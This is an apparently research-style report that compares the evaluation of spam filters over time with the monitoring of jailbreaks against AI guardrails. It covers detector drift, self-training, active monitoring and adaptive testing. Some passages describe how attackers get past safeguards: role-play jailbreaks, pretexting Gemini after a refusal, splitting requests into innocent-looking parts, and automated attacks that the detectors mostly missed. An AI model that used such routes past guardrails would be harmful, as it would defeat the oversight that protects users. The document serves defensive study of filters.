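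### How the filter gets its labels

Immediate feedback simulates an ideal user who reads each message as soon as it arrives and reports every mistake. In 2006, the track added delayed feedback, in which labels arrived an average of 500 to 1,000 messages late, or several days in real time. The delay tripled the error of the leading filter on the English public collection, from a (1−ROCA)% of 0.054 to 0.167.

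*TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2007) adds partial feedback, which models users who never report errors, and active learning, in which the filter chooses a limited number of messages to have labeled. *TREC 2007 Public Corpus* (Cormack and Lynam) gives the settings for a collection of 75,419 messages that one server received in three months. *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track* (Sculley and Wachman) tests a support vector machine, which learns a weighted sum much as logistic regression does, under all four arrangements.

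| Feedback | Labels the filter received | (1−ROCA)% |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | All 75,419 | 0.0103 |
| Delayed | The first 10,000 only | 0.0225 |
| Partial | 30,388, all for one recipient's mail | 0.0858 |
| Active learning | 1,000, chosen by the filter | 0.0144 |

The filter did worst with partial feedback, although it received three times as many labels as with delayed feedback. Its (1−ROCA)% was 0.019 on mail to the recipient who supplied the labels, but 1.75 on mail to everyone else. A guardrail that learns mostly from one large customer's complaints could fail other customers in the same way.

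With active learning, the filter received labels for messages that scored close to the threshold, and it nearly matched the result for full feedback with labels for one message in 75. This result depended on which messages were labelled. When Sculley and Wachman labelled the first 1,000 messages instead, (1−ROCA)% was 0.11, and when they labelled 1,000 random messages, it was 2.95.

TREC also had to deal with privacy, because publishing people's mail requires the consent of everyone who wrote to them as well as their own. The organisers therefore used both public and private collections. Participants ran their own filters on the public ones, such as a 2005 collection that mixed Enron employees' mail with newer spam that the organisers had altered to look as if it had arrived at Enron. For the private collections, participants submitted their filters and the owners of the mail ran them, so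 developers never saw the messages and could not tune a filter to them. AI companies could test outside guardrails on their own logs in the same way, without showing anyone their users' conversations.

### One person's mail over eight months

Cormack and Lynam developed the method on 49,086 messages that one person received between August 2003 and March 2004, of which 40,048 were spam and 9,038 were legitimate. They tested five filters that rely entirely on learning from examples and several configurations of SpamAssassin, which combines hand-written rules with a learning component.

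With immediate and correct feedback, SpamAssassin lost 0.07% of the ham (95% confidence interval 0.02% to 0.14%) and missed 1.51% of the spam. It lost six ham messages, none of them personal letters. The rules without the learning component lost 0.19% of the ham and missed 9.49% of the spam.

Because the rules stayed the same for all eight months, any trend in their errors had to come from the mail. Cormack and Lynam fitted a curve to the errors and estimated that the rules' miss rate rose from 7.73% at the start to 11.37% at the end. The supervised filter's miss rate went from 1.68% to 1.36%, a change that could be due to chance. Running a fixed filter alongside the one under test is an easy way to find out whether the stream has become harder to filter, and AI companies could use last year's guardrail as the fixed filter.

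Cormack and Lynam interpret the rise as adaptation by spammers. But only about half of the spam that got past the rules was advertising. About 24% were bounce messages, sent to the recipient because spammers had forged that address, and 20% carried viruses. Changes in the volume of bounces and viruses would affect the miss rate even if no advertiser had reworded anything, so the figures are stronger evidence of drift than of adaptation.

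### Ten months of jailbreaks

The closest counterpart for AI filters is a stream of prompts covering February to December 2023, which Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*. They would have preferred a model provider's traffic, but privacy restrictions made that impossible. The stream contains 19,650 harmless prompts and about 3,900 jailbreaks. They considered only universal, handwritten jailbreaks that work in a single message.

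The harmless prompts are real, dated prompts from WildChat. Before using them, Piet and colleagues checked the 1,200 WildChat prompts that had drawn toxic answers and found 54 jailbreaks. About 900 of the jailbreaks in the dataset come from dated posts on forums and prompt-sharing sites. Piet and colleagues relabelled these posts because the existing labels were unreliable.

The other 3,000 jailbreaks are simulated using votes from JailbreakChat, a website where people uploaded jailbreaks and voted on them. Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived snapshots of the votes, interpolated the votes between snapshots, and kept 76 jailbreaks. They then drew ten uses for each day, each with an even chance of imitating a novice or an experienced user. Novices chose a jailbreak with a probability proportional to its net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), and experienced users with a probability proportional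 to how fast its net votes were rising. Each drawn jailbreak then received a different harmful request. More than three quarters of the jailbreaks in the stream are therefore repeats of 76 templates, and the mix changes smoothly because of the interpolation. Both features make it easier for a detector to keep up.

The detector was a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, which Piet and colleagues trained on one month of prompts with labels made or checked by people. Without further training, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Over the whole test period, it missed 4.2% of jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and 2.0% at a rate of 1%. The study may understate how much the detector worsened over time, because Meta released the underlying model in 2024 and its general training text could include jailbreaks that people published later in 2023.

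Piet and colleagues then had the detector label each week's new prompts, and retrained it weekly on all the data so far as if its labels were correct. It missed 0.3% of jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the same as a detector retrained each week with the true labels. They attribute this to the slow drift, since a week-old detector still classifies nearly all new prompts correctly. With a month of initial labels, retraining once a month worked equally well at the end of the period.

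Self-training worked much less well when people had labelled only the first week. The table shows the miss rates for this case.

| Retraining | False alarm rate | Weekly | Monthly | Every two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With true labels | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| With its own labels | 0.3% | 2.7% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| With its own labels | 1% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.7% |

Without retraining, the detector missed 4.5% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, and 2.0% at a rate of 1%. Retraining it every two months on its own labels therefore didn't help at the 0.3% rate, and every self-training schedule increased misses at the 1% rate. Piet and colleagues ran each variation only once, so small differences between them mean little.

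They also tried to reduce computation by retraining the detector only on the half of the prompts it was least certain about. With a month of initial labels and a false alarm rate of 1%, the miss rate rose from 0.2% to 2.2%. Sculley and Wachman's filter had gained most from uncertain messages, but it had the true labels for them. A filter's own labels are most likely to be wrong on the items it is least certain about.

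Piet and colleagues also tested the self-trained detector on AutoDAN and GCG, two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the stream and in which a program searches for the wording. The detector caught 9% of 1,600 AutoDAN prompts and 12% of 1,200 GCG prompts. If these attacks had arrived in real traffic, it would have labelled about nine in ten of them harmless and trained on those labels.

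For such cases they built a second system, called active monitoring. It runs after the model has given a harmful answer, removing the harmful request from the prompt and combining what is left with ten other harmful requests. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system reports a jailbreak. It caught 40% of the AutoDAN prompts and 59% of the GCG prompts. On the main stream, though, it missed 18.5% of jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 1%, or 4.1% counting only jailbreaks that drew a harmful answer. It is better suited to finding new attacks for analysts than to blocking them, and it only works on prompts that the filter has let through.

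### Why self-training did worse on spam

Cormack and Lynam had also tried self-training, by giving SpamAssassin its own verdicts as feedback. It missed 8.11% of the spam over the eight months, compared with 1.51% with correct feedback and 9.49% for the rules alone. It improved with time, with the fitted miss rate falling from 18% at the start to 2.7% at the end, but the curve fits this run poorly because the filter missed less spam before a wave of virus mail arrived than in the period after it.

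The difference is probably due to the starting point. The jailbreak detector began with a month of labelled examples, whereas the spam filter had no labelled mail and started from the verdicts of rules that missed nearly a tenth of the spam. Every miss became a training example of ham. Of the 12,274 messages the filter accepted as ham and learned from, 3,246 (26%) were spam. At a miss rate of 0.3%, the jailbreak detector would have added about a dozen jailbreaks to nearly 20,000 harmless examples. Piet and colleagues' results with one week of labels fit this explanation, since the detector's later labels were less accurate when it had a worse start.

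The share of unwanted messages in each stream also mattered. Spam made up 82% of the mail, but jailbreaks made up only 17% of the prompts. If each filter had missed 1% of the unwanted messages, about 4% of the accepted mail would have been spam, while only 0.2% of the accepted prompts would have been jailbreaks. The mail also changed more abruptly than the prompts, with waves of viruses and bounce messages. The two studies also used very different learning methods, so we cannot tell how much each cause contributed.

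Attacks probably make up far less than 17% of real AI traffic, and if so, false alarms are the greater danger to self-training. In the earlier example of a million prompts, about ten of every eleven alarms were false, so most of the "attacks" used to retrain a filter on its own verdicts would be harmless prompts. In Piet and colleagues' stream, the same false alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 20 wrong examples among almost 3,900 right ones. Their result therefore does not show that a provider could do without human labels.

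In the long run, the self-trained spam filter still did better than fixed rules that never learned. By the end of the eight months, it was missing 2.7% of spam, while the fixed rules were missing 11.4%. The averages for the whole period were much closer, at 8.11% and 9.49%, which is a good reason to report error rates by date.

### When the labels are less accurate than the filter

Even a conscientious user gives imperfect feedback. The recipient in Cormack and Lynam's study corrected the filter throughout the eight months, but 1.06% of the spam still ended up mislabeled. Much of this mislabeled spam came from a single burst of bounce messages, which the recipient skipped because there were so many.

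Most labels are less accurate than that. Cormack and Kołcz cite error rates of 3% to 7% for people explicitly asked to classify messages, while the best spam filters had an overall error rate below 0.5% on carefully labelled mail. In their own data, volunteers on the web labelled 80,476 messages from the 2005 public collection at least twice. Two labels for the same message disagreed 10% of the time. If each labeller is wrong independently with probability e, two of them disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so 10% disagreement implies that e is about 5%.

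Errors of this size can hide the differences between good filters. In an example from Cormack and Kołcz, the labels are wrong 6% of the time. A filter with a true error rate of 0.5% will then appear to have a rate between 5.5% and 6.5%, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes as the labellers. A filter with a true rate of 1% will appear to have a rate between 5% and 7%, so it may look better than the first. A single label can also matter. Sculley and Wachman traced a sudden jump in the measured error of all their filters to one message, a German stock tip in capital letters that the official labels listed as ham.

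A filter can be more accurate than the labels it learned from, because the random mistakes of many labellers partly cancel out. Cormack and Kołcz used this to build better labels, training 17 filters on the volunteers' labels and combining their scores by logistic regression into a single verdict on each message. Their best filter had an apparent error rate of 6.76% against another set of volunteers' labels, 1.82% against TREC's official labels and 0.85% against the combined labels.

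A low error rate could be circular if the filters helped to make the labels used to measure it. Cormack and Kołcz therefore took the messages on which two sets of labels differed and checked which set agreed more often with a third, independent labeller, which only has to be more accurate than chance. By this test, the combined labels were better than TREC's. Cormack and Kołcz acknowledge that the combined labels may still contain some "group think", since all the filters used only the text. AI guardrails carry the same risk. If every filter in the group misses a new jailbreak, the combined label will be "harmless", and the miss won't count as an error for any of them.

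Some items have no single correct label. *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail*, by Yih, McCann and Kolcz, describes messages that could reasonably count as either spam or good mail, and users often disagree about them. AI companies face the same difficulty with questions about chemistry or computer security that could help either a student or an attacker. Testers can report such items separately, so that disagreements about policy do not count as filter errors.

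AI companies may also have very few labels. *CorrectGuard* (2026) describes a setting with no labelled production data, and warns that privacy rules may keep even automated evaluators from reading the prompts. It uses a second model, trained on 13 public datasets, to estimate whether a guardrail's verdict is correct. The quality of those estimates depends on how closely the public data resemble production traffic.

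### Live traffic in 2026

Recent work on live traffic is mostly about detecting new attacks. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how the security company Sangfor has updated its guardrail since April 2026. The system measures how far each conversation is from its ten nearest neighbours in the training data and sets aside the most unusual conversations. When at least 30 of these form a cluster, staff decide whether it is a new kind of harm, harmless drift or noise. This works for new topics, but Ming and colleagues think the system can't reliably detect new jailbreak techniques automatically. To find those, staff rely on reports from customers, internal attack exercises, research papers and security forums.

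Over six rounds of updates, the guardrail overtook larger guardrails that were not updated, as measured on test sets for six new threats. The comparison favours the updated filter, because the system had generated training data for those same threats. The result is good evidence that updates work once somebody has identified a threat, but it doesn't measure the filter's miss rate on threats that nobody noticed.

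*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes an alarm for the whole stream of prompts. An ordinary guardrail still classifies individual prompts, while a second detector monitors whether the mix of incoming attacks has changed enough to justify an investigation or recalibration. The second detector does not need labels showing whether attacks succeeded, so it could run where labels are scarce.

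Miss rates on live traffic are hard to measure because missed attacks are rare. *Persona Guardrail* reports that in production its filter wrongly blocks less than 1% of requests and wrongly allows less than 2%. The rate of wrongly blocked requests is much easier to check than the rate of wrongly allowed ones. If 100 in a million prompts are attacks and the filter misses 1% of them, testers would have to check about a million randomly chosen prompts to find one missed attack. They can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from prompts that scored just below the threshold, but they will then find few of the attacks that the filter gave very low scores.

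### Recorded attackers cannot react

The main limit of a replay is that attackers can't react to the filter being tested. Spammers in 2003 wrote their messages to get past the filters of the time, and the recording contains the same messages whether the new filter blocks all of them or none. In real use, spammers whose mail stopped arriving would change it or give up. A replay therefore measures how well a filter keeps up with changes that would have happened without it. Cormack and Lynam acknowledge that nobody had yet studied how far spam could adapt to better filters, and Piet and colleagues explicitly assume that attackers do not know about the detector or do not try to evade it.

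Collecting new mail from the same source is a partial remedy. For the 2006 track, Cormack used mail that the recipient from the first study had received about two years later, sampled to match the original collection's size and share of spam. Spammers had those two years to respond to filters that learn, yet the new mail was no harder to classify. This is evidence that such filters stay effective, but the spammers had been responding to the filters in wide use, which were not necessarily the ones TREC tested.

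A filter can do well in a replay and still offer almost no protection against an attack aimed at it. *REPLICANT* (2026) shows this with malware detectors. Retraining on new samples as they appeared gave the best ordinary performance over time, with a score of 49.8 based on F1. But attack programs that had learned to disguise malware still succeeded 98.2% of the time if they were developed with inside knowledge of the detector, and 88.5% of the time without it, even though they dated from an earlier period and did not adapt to the retraining. When the retraining data also included disguised malware, the success rate of the attack with inside knowledge fell to 0.6%. The score for ordinary performance was almost unchanged at 49.0, so a replay without such attacks would have rated the two detectors as practically equal.

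## How spammers and jailbreakers respond to filters

Replaying past attacks against a new filter cannot show how attackers would react to it, but a long enough record of attacks may show how they reacted to the filters in use at the time. Adaptation, the change that adversaries make because of a filter, is hard to isolate in such a record because spam and jailbreaks also change for many other reasons.

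### Separating adaptation from other drift

*Is Email Business Dying?* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2014) studied 5.5 million spam messages from 1998 to 2013 and found large changes in subject and format. Business news was the most common topic until 2004, after which software, adult products, medical products and several others each led at times. Some of these changes may have been attempts to evade filters, but a spammer who switches from selling software to selling pills has changed products rather than adapted to a filter. Spam volume rose in May 2002 and then fell sharply until July, and the paper lists new tricks by spammers, better filters and new laws among the possible causes.

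If adversaries are adapting to filters, their use of a technique should decline after filters begin to detect it, and by more than their use of similar techniques that filters do not detect. Suppose a way of disguising words appears in 10% of spam before filters detect it and in 4% a year later. This decline alone is weak evidence of adaptation, because most techniques eventually fall out of use anyway. If a similar disguise that no filter detects fell from 10% to 7% over the same year, that general decline would explain about three of the six percentage points, and the filters could plausibly account for the other three.

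### Six filter releases and twelve years of spam

Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues tested filters of different ages on spam of different ages in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*. They ran six releases of the open-source filter SpamAssassin, dated from October 2002 to June 2009, on 2,223,353 messages that spam traps had collected between 1998 and early 2010. Each SpamAssassin rule checks for one technique, such as a misspelled drug name or an invalid date, and adds points to the message's score. A message counts as spam if its score is above 5. Each new release added some rules and dropped others. They switched off the rules that consult blacklists because old versions of the blacklists were not always available. They used no legitimate mail, so the study gives no false alarm rates.

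For each release, the average number of newly added rules that a message matched peaked around the year of the release and then fell. The exception was release 3.3.0, which was so recent that spammers had had little time to respond.

Next, Calais Guerra and colleagues compared the releases using each one's complete set of rules. They counted the release with the most matching rules as the best match for a message. Every release except the oldest did best on spam from the year before it came out. Release 3.2.0, from January 2007, was the best match for over 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007. They conclude that spammers notice when a filter detects their tactics and stop using those tactics.

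However, rules fitted to last year's spam would become less effective even if no spammer reacted to them. If spammers ran one campaign a year and replaced it every January out of habit, rules based on last year's campaign and released in January would match last year's spam perfectly but this year's hardly at all. Developers also tend to write rules for techniques that have become common, and a technique at its peak can only become less common.

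The figures for release 3.2.0 fit both readings. They are also less dramatic than they look, because they only rank releases against each other. A release can lose first place while catching as much spam as before, if another release matches the same messages with more rules. Release 3.3.0 came out in 2009, so its developers had seen the spam of 2007, but it also beat release 3.2.0 on spam from several earlier years, though not 2006.

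The way the spam was collected may also have made 2006 unusual. Guenter explains in *SPAM Archive*, the page where he publishes the collection, that one of his traps accepted mail to any address at its domain. It received so much spam during 2006 that he switched it off. He describes the extra messages as duplicates of spam he also received elsewhere, so closing the trap would not have removed whole kinds of spam, but it could have changed their proportions. That change may explain part of the fall from 65% to 30%.

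Spammers cannot have reacted to a filter that was never used to block mail, so testing such filters helps show whether accuracy falls for other reasons. Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda (2018), in *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, trained a separate logistic regression filter on each year of Guenter's spam from 2000 to 2016 and tested it on the other years. The filter trained on spam from 2000 was much less accurate on mail from after 2001, so a filter can lose accuracy without anyone reacting to it. But that filter had few training examples, and the filters trained on spam from 2005, 2010 and 2015 remained quite accurate in all years.

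This doesn't necessarily show that fading isn't inevitable, because all the legitimate mail came from Enron employees around 2000 and 2001, and the filters may have been recognising its source. Some of the strongest signs of spam were character encodings that may simply have been rare at Enron.

SpamAssassin's history allows a better test of whether spammers respond to detection or just follow fashion, but Calais Guerra and colleagues did not run it systematically. The last five releases together dropped over 1,200 rules. If spammers respond to detection, some of the techniques those rules caught should have come back once the rules were gone. Fashion would not explain a return at that moment. The share of spam that release 3.2.0 matched best rose again in 2010, which hints at such a return. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that spammers had gone back to a tactic that the newer release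 detected poorly.

### Techniques that die out and techniques that persist

In a 2006 study, Pu and Webb traced how often individual techniques appeared in spam over time. They described two main patterns, using names borrowed from evolutionary biology. In extinction, use of a technique falls to zero or nearly zero. In co-existence, spammers keep using a technique even though filters detect it. Pu and Webb called all other patterns complex.

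Their example of a declining technique is using HTML, the code that formats web pages and many emails, to hide words from filters. The technique became common in 2003 and slowly declined from the end of that year, which Pu and Webb attributed to filters. Calais Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin's rules against it first appeared in release 3.0.0, in June 2004, and took this as support for that explanation. But the decline had started about six months before the release, so the dates do not show that the release caused it. Other filters may have detected the technique earlier, and spammers could have read SpamAssassin's code while it was in development.

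Spammers kept using illegal characters in subject lines after SpamAssassin began to detect them with release 2.6.4 in 2003. The share of spam containing them fell at first but then grew, averaging about 1% before the release and 5% after it. It declined only after 2008.

Calais Guerra and colleagues list ten spam techniques that declined and ten that persisted. Subject lines entirely in capitals fell from 13% of spam to 1%, and a type of invalid message ID fell from 23% to 1%. A spammer who installs new bulk-mail software may change several such details at once without knowing that any filter looked for them. Five of the ten techniques that persisted involve the name that the sending computer gives the mail server to identify itself. Spammers were moving to networks of hijacked computers in these years, which could have made such names more common whether or not filters detected them.

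Pu and Webb counted far more extinctions than survivals, but the count depends on how they defined the two terms, and they did not publish their definitions. In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman repeated the study with 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007 and wrote their own definitions.

| Pattern | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 48% | 51% |
| Co-existence | 13% | 31% |
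| Complex | 39% | 18% |

Irwin and Friedman measured how much a technique fluctuates by adding up the absolute monthly changes in its share of spam, Σ|f(n) − f(n+1)|, where f(n) is its share in month n. They classified techniques with a sum above a cutoff as "complex". They scored the others by adding points for each month a technique appeared and subtracting points for each month it didn't, with the latest months counting most. They classified techniques with a positive score as "co-existing" and the rest as "extinct".

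Under this rule, any technique missing from the last month counts as extinct. Irwin and Friedman had an average of 3,385 messages a month. If a technique steadily appeared in one message out of 5,000, the chance of not finding it in a month of that size would be (1 − 1/5000)^3385, or about 51%. Their extinct group also includes techniques that were hardly ever present. The finding that about half of all techniques die out is therefore weak evidence of how often filters eliminate them.

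### How fast spam changes

At a conference at MIT in January 2004, Terry Sullivan argued that rapid change in spam was a myth. He had applied SpamAssassin's rules to one person's spam and used principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a few combined ones. Two combined measurements captured 86% of the variation between messages. According to Calais Guerra and colleagues, the one that accounted for 70% did not change over time, while the other, which accounted for only 16%, did. They put the number of messages at 2,500, but Juntunen (2004), who had supplied the spam, put it at about 12,000, saved since late 2000. He was writing to a group of filter developers who were worried about testing on old mail, and he told them that spam changed much more slowly than people thought.

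Sullivan's method favours this conclusion. SpamAssassin's rules detect only techniques that its developers already knew, so a new trick shows up at most as a lack of matches. The 16% also measures variation between messages, and a small change in wording can be enough to get past a filter. In *The Spammers' Compendium*, a conference talk given five years after first cataloguing spammers' tricks, Graham-Cumming described spammers as "still constantly innovating". Both descriptions can be accurate if new tricks appear all the time but most spam doesn't use them.

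In *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (American Scientist, 2007), the columnist Brian Hayes searched 88,324 spam messages he had received over three years for 113 spellings of "Viagra". The ordinary spellings were by far the most common, although any filter could recognise them. Disguised spellings usually arrived in large numbers for a few months and then paused. Hayes found few signs of software that invents a new spelling for every message, the obvious way to defeat a filter that learns words. Because the spellings came and went together, he inferred that a few people sent most of the messages. His filter caught nearly all of them, whatever the spelling.

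Hayes also doubted that every spammer wants to get past the filter, since some customers may look in their spam folders for what spammers sell. If he is right, some of the spam that filters catch comes from spammers who have no reason to adapt.

### What a mixed population does to the average

Calais Guerra and colleagues found old and new spam techniques in use together in every year they studied. In 2010, the newest filter release was the best match for 60% of spam, and older releases were better for the rest. To see which messages each release caught, they sorted the whole collection into four groups by the releases' verdicts. The last column below is the average of the four catch rates, weighted by group size.

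| Release | Group 1 (12% of spam) | Group 2 (11%) | Group 3 (41%) | Group 4 (36%) | All spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4.3 (2002) | 18% | 17% | 57% | 7% | 30% |
| 2.6.4 (2003) | 20% | 15% | 79% | 6% | 39% |
| 3.0.0 (2004) | 1% | 2% | 83% | 2% | 35% |
| 3.1.0 (2005) | 2% | 2% | 88% | 22% | 44% |
| 3.2.0 (2007) | 0% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 80% |
| 3.3.0 (2009) | 100% | 0% | 97% | 99% | 87% |

The newest release caught about 87% of all spam and essentially none of group 2. A spammer in that group faced no effective filter, and the average gives no sign of it. (The catch rates are so extreme partly because the groups were formed from the verdicts themselves, and the releases would have caught more with their blacklists switched on.)

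The newest release, 3.3.0, also missed some spam that an older release caught. Release 3.2.0 caught a third of group 2, and using both releases would have raised the catch rate to about 92%, though probably with more false alarms. Calais Guerra and colleagues recommend combining old and new filters for this reason. They also noticed that SpamAssassin's developers seemed to write rules mainly for kinds of spam that made up at least 10% of the total. That is sensible when harm depends on volume, but it would be a poor approach to AI misuse, where a small group of skilled attackers may do most of the damage.

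Group 2's share of spam peaked before 2002, but Guenter's files for 1998 to 2001 make up only about 1.5% of the compressed size of the files for 1998 to 2009. Unless the early messages were much smaller than later ones, most of the 11% must have arrived after 2001, as a minor but persistent part of the spam.

When attackers differ in skill, a filter's average catch rate can also change without any of them changing method. Suppose a filter faces 1,000 attacks a month, 900 from novices and 100 from experts, and catches 99% of the novices' attacks and 20% of the experts'. It catches 911 attacks, or 91%, and misses 89. Then half the novices give up. The filter now catches about 466 of 550 attacks, or 85%, and misses about 84. The catch rate has fallen by six points, although the filter still catches the same share of each group's attacks and fewer attacks get through.

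If a filter's catch rate falls, someone might wrongly conclude that attackers have found a way around it. The rate can also rise without anyone being better protected, for example when one careless spammer sends an enormous number of messages that any filter would stop. To distinguish these cases from adaptation, analysts need the number of attempts and the catch rate for each kind of attack, and ideally for each attacker.

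### What people who share jailbreaks do

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest record of how jailbreaks spread. It covers 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people posted on Reddit, the chat platform Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets, between December 2022 and December 2023. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, but 28 kept posting them for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. The most active account posted 36 in 250 days and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models, including GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

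Shen and colleagues grouped the prompts into 131 clusters by similarity of wording. About nine in ten clusters had fewer than nine prompts, and these small clusters lasted 42 days on average. The 11 larger ones lasted 208 days. The oldest of them, in which the user asks the model to play a character without restrictions, first appeared in January 2023 and stopped spreading after October. Shen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's repeated fixes may have been the reason.

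OpenAI's update to ChatGPT on 6 November 2023 could offer a test of this. After the update, about 71% of the jailbreaks they tested worked in fewer than one attempt in ten. The oldest cluster had already stopped spreading by then, so this update cannot have stopped it, though earlier updates could have. Their data collection ended in December, too soon to show how people responded.

Prompt length is better evidence of adaptation. Jailbreaks grew longer over the year, and their average length peaked in June, September and November, when OpenAI released versions of ChatGPT with stronger protections. However, most sharing also moved from Reddit and Discord to websites in September, and websites may attract longer prompts.

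The clearest sign of adaptation in this study is secrecy. One cluster took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit and 109 days to reach the websites. Shen and colleagues read the discussions and found people asking others not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. These people responded to the defenders by hiding a method that worked instead of changing it, so public collections probably underrepresent the jailbreaks that work longest.

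*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) found no evidence of an arms race in 2.2 million chatbot conversations. The study compared jailbreak attempts with ordinary conversations on twelve measures of complexity, such as vocabulary, readability and how well the text compresses. Nearly all the differences were negligible. One of the largest was in length, where a successful jailbreak was longer than an ordinary conversation in about 60% of random pairs (a Cliff's delta of 0.20).

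Only one of the six datasets Creo and colleagues studied, WildChat, covered a long enough period to show trends. The chatbot's answers became less toxic in June 2023 and stayed that way except for a small rise in the last month. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop to a model update. The toxicity and complexity of what users wrote hardly changed. They conclude that ordinary users have reached a ceiling and that defenders need not expect endless escalation.

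The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, mainly because of how the study defines a jailbreak. A conversation counts as a successful jailbreak if a program rates both the user's messages and the answers as toxic. An exchange of insults would therefore count as a jailbreak, but a polite request for help with a weapon would not. Attackers can also change methods without writing more complex text, for instance by splitting a request into harmless-looking parts. The study does suggest that most users didn't respond to the June update with longer or more elaborate prompts. It cannot show what the few persistent attackers did, because any change they made would be too small to see in the average.

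More recent field data are scarcer. Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *PrompTrend*, collected 198 attacks from online communities between January and May 2025 and tested them on nine commercial models. Psychological manipulation worked better than technical tricks, and many attacks that worked on one model failed on others. In their review of earlier work, Gasmi and colleagues write that new variants often appear within days of a fix, but their own results cannot confirm this because they are a single snapshot. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (October 2026) still relies on the 2023 collection by Shen and colleagues to describe jailbreakers' strategies.

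AI companies also publish reports about users they have caught. In November 2025, Google described an attacker who asked its model Gemini to find weaknesses in a computer system the attacker had already broken into. Gemini refused. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a security competition, got help, and used the same pretext in later requests. This is adaptation in the strict sense, because the same person changed method in response to a refusal. That month, Anthropic also reported that spies had posed as employees of a security firm and divided an attack into small tasks that looked innocent. But companies choose which cases to publish and learn only of the attackers they detect, so these reports cannot show how often attackers adapt or how many give up.

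### The logs that would fill the gap

Researchers have a far longer record of spam than of jailbreaks. Guenter has collected spam since early 1998 and was still updating the archive in August 2026, although far less has arrived since he let his main domain expire in 2018. For jailbreaks, researchers have about a year of forum posts, the partly simulated ten-month stream that Piet and colleagues assembled, and a few shorter collections. Neither the forum posts nor the stream shows what an attacker did after a particular filter blocked an attempt.

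AI providers could record how attackers respond to filters. For every suspected attack, the log would need the time, the account, the type of technique, the filter's version, score and verdict, and whether the model gave a harmful answer. It must include blocked attempts, since those are what attackers react to. Analysts could then follow each account after its first block and count how many users repeat the request, reword it, switch techniques or stop. An account that stops may belong to someone who has opened a new one or moved to a competitor, so providers would have to link related accounts and share information with each other.

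The log would also need the date of every change to the filter. Whenever developers learn to detect a new technique, they could run the new filter over stored prompts, as Calais Guerra and colleagues did when they applied rules from 2009 to mail from 1998. That would show whether the technique was already declining before the filter could detect it.

A provider could supply the missing comparison by enforcing a new rule for a random half of accounts and, for a few weeks, only recording what the rule would have blocked for the other half. If the technique declined equally in both halves, it more likely fell out of fashion than declined because of the rule, unless attackers in the two halves were sharing information. A provider would not want to leave half its accounts open to the most dangerous requests, but it could run the experiment on less serious misuse. It could publish weekly counts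 for each technique without releasing anyone's conversations.

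## Testing against an attacker who knows the filter

Providers can find out how attackers will respond to a filter before it goes into use, instead of waiting for their logs to show it. Testers can play the attacker and keep changing their attacks until one gets through.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between two players. One builds a filter to separate spam from legitimate messages. The other, the spammer, decides how to alter each spam message before sending it but cannot change other people's legitimate messages. In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 points for every spam message delivered and, in the simplest version, lost one point for every word added. The filter's builder gained one point for every correct verdict, lost one for every missed spam message and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for every legitimate message blocked.

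The filter used naive Bayes, which adds up a weight for each word much as logistic regression does. Suppose a message scores 5 above the threshold, and each innocent-looking word the spammer adds lowers the score by 0.5. Ten words bring it down to the threshold. The spammer loses 10 points for adding them but gains 20 for a delivery, so adding them is worthwhile. A message that scores 12 above the threshold would need 24 words, which would lose the spammer more points than a delivery gains, so the spammer sends it unchanged.

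A builder who knows how much the spammer loses by making each change to a message can do the same calculation and predict the disguised messages. If x′ is the message that arrives, the improved filter replaces the usual estimate of P(x′ | spam) with the sum of P(x | spam) over every original message x that the spammer would have sent as x′. The filter then treats an innocent-looking message as suspicious if the spammer could have turned many spam messages into it with little loss.

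Dalvi and colleagues compared an ordinary spam filter with one that anticipated the spammer, using 2,412 messages from a mailing list for linguists and 481 spam messages. With the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate messages, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages and blocked two legitimate ones. Once the spammer added words, the ordinary filter missed all 481 spam messages, while the filter that anticipated the spammer missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages. It blocked fewer legitimate messages because a competent spammer would have disguised any message that was easy to disguise, so a message that still looked like spam was more likely to be legitimate. Anticipation helped less when the spammer replaced words with synonyms; it reduced the misses from 408 to 164.

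These results assume that both players know each other's costs, and that the spammer knows the old filter's weights but does not expect a new filter. When Dalvi and colleagues let the word-adding game continue, it never settled. Innocent words became signs of spam once the spammer used them, so the spammer dropped them, and the next filter treated them as innocent again. The 93 misses therefore come from a single round in which the builder moved last.

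### What the attacker knows, sees and may spend

In an adaptive test, testers design or tune the attack against the particular defence. The result means little unless they report what the attacker knew, what feedback each attempt produced and what budget the attacker had. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer knew every weight, needed no feedback because the score was easy to calculate, and had a budget of about 20 words per message.

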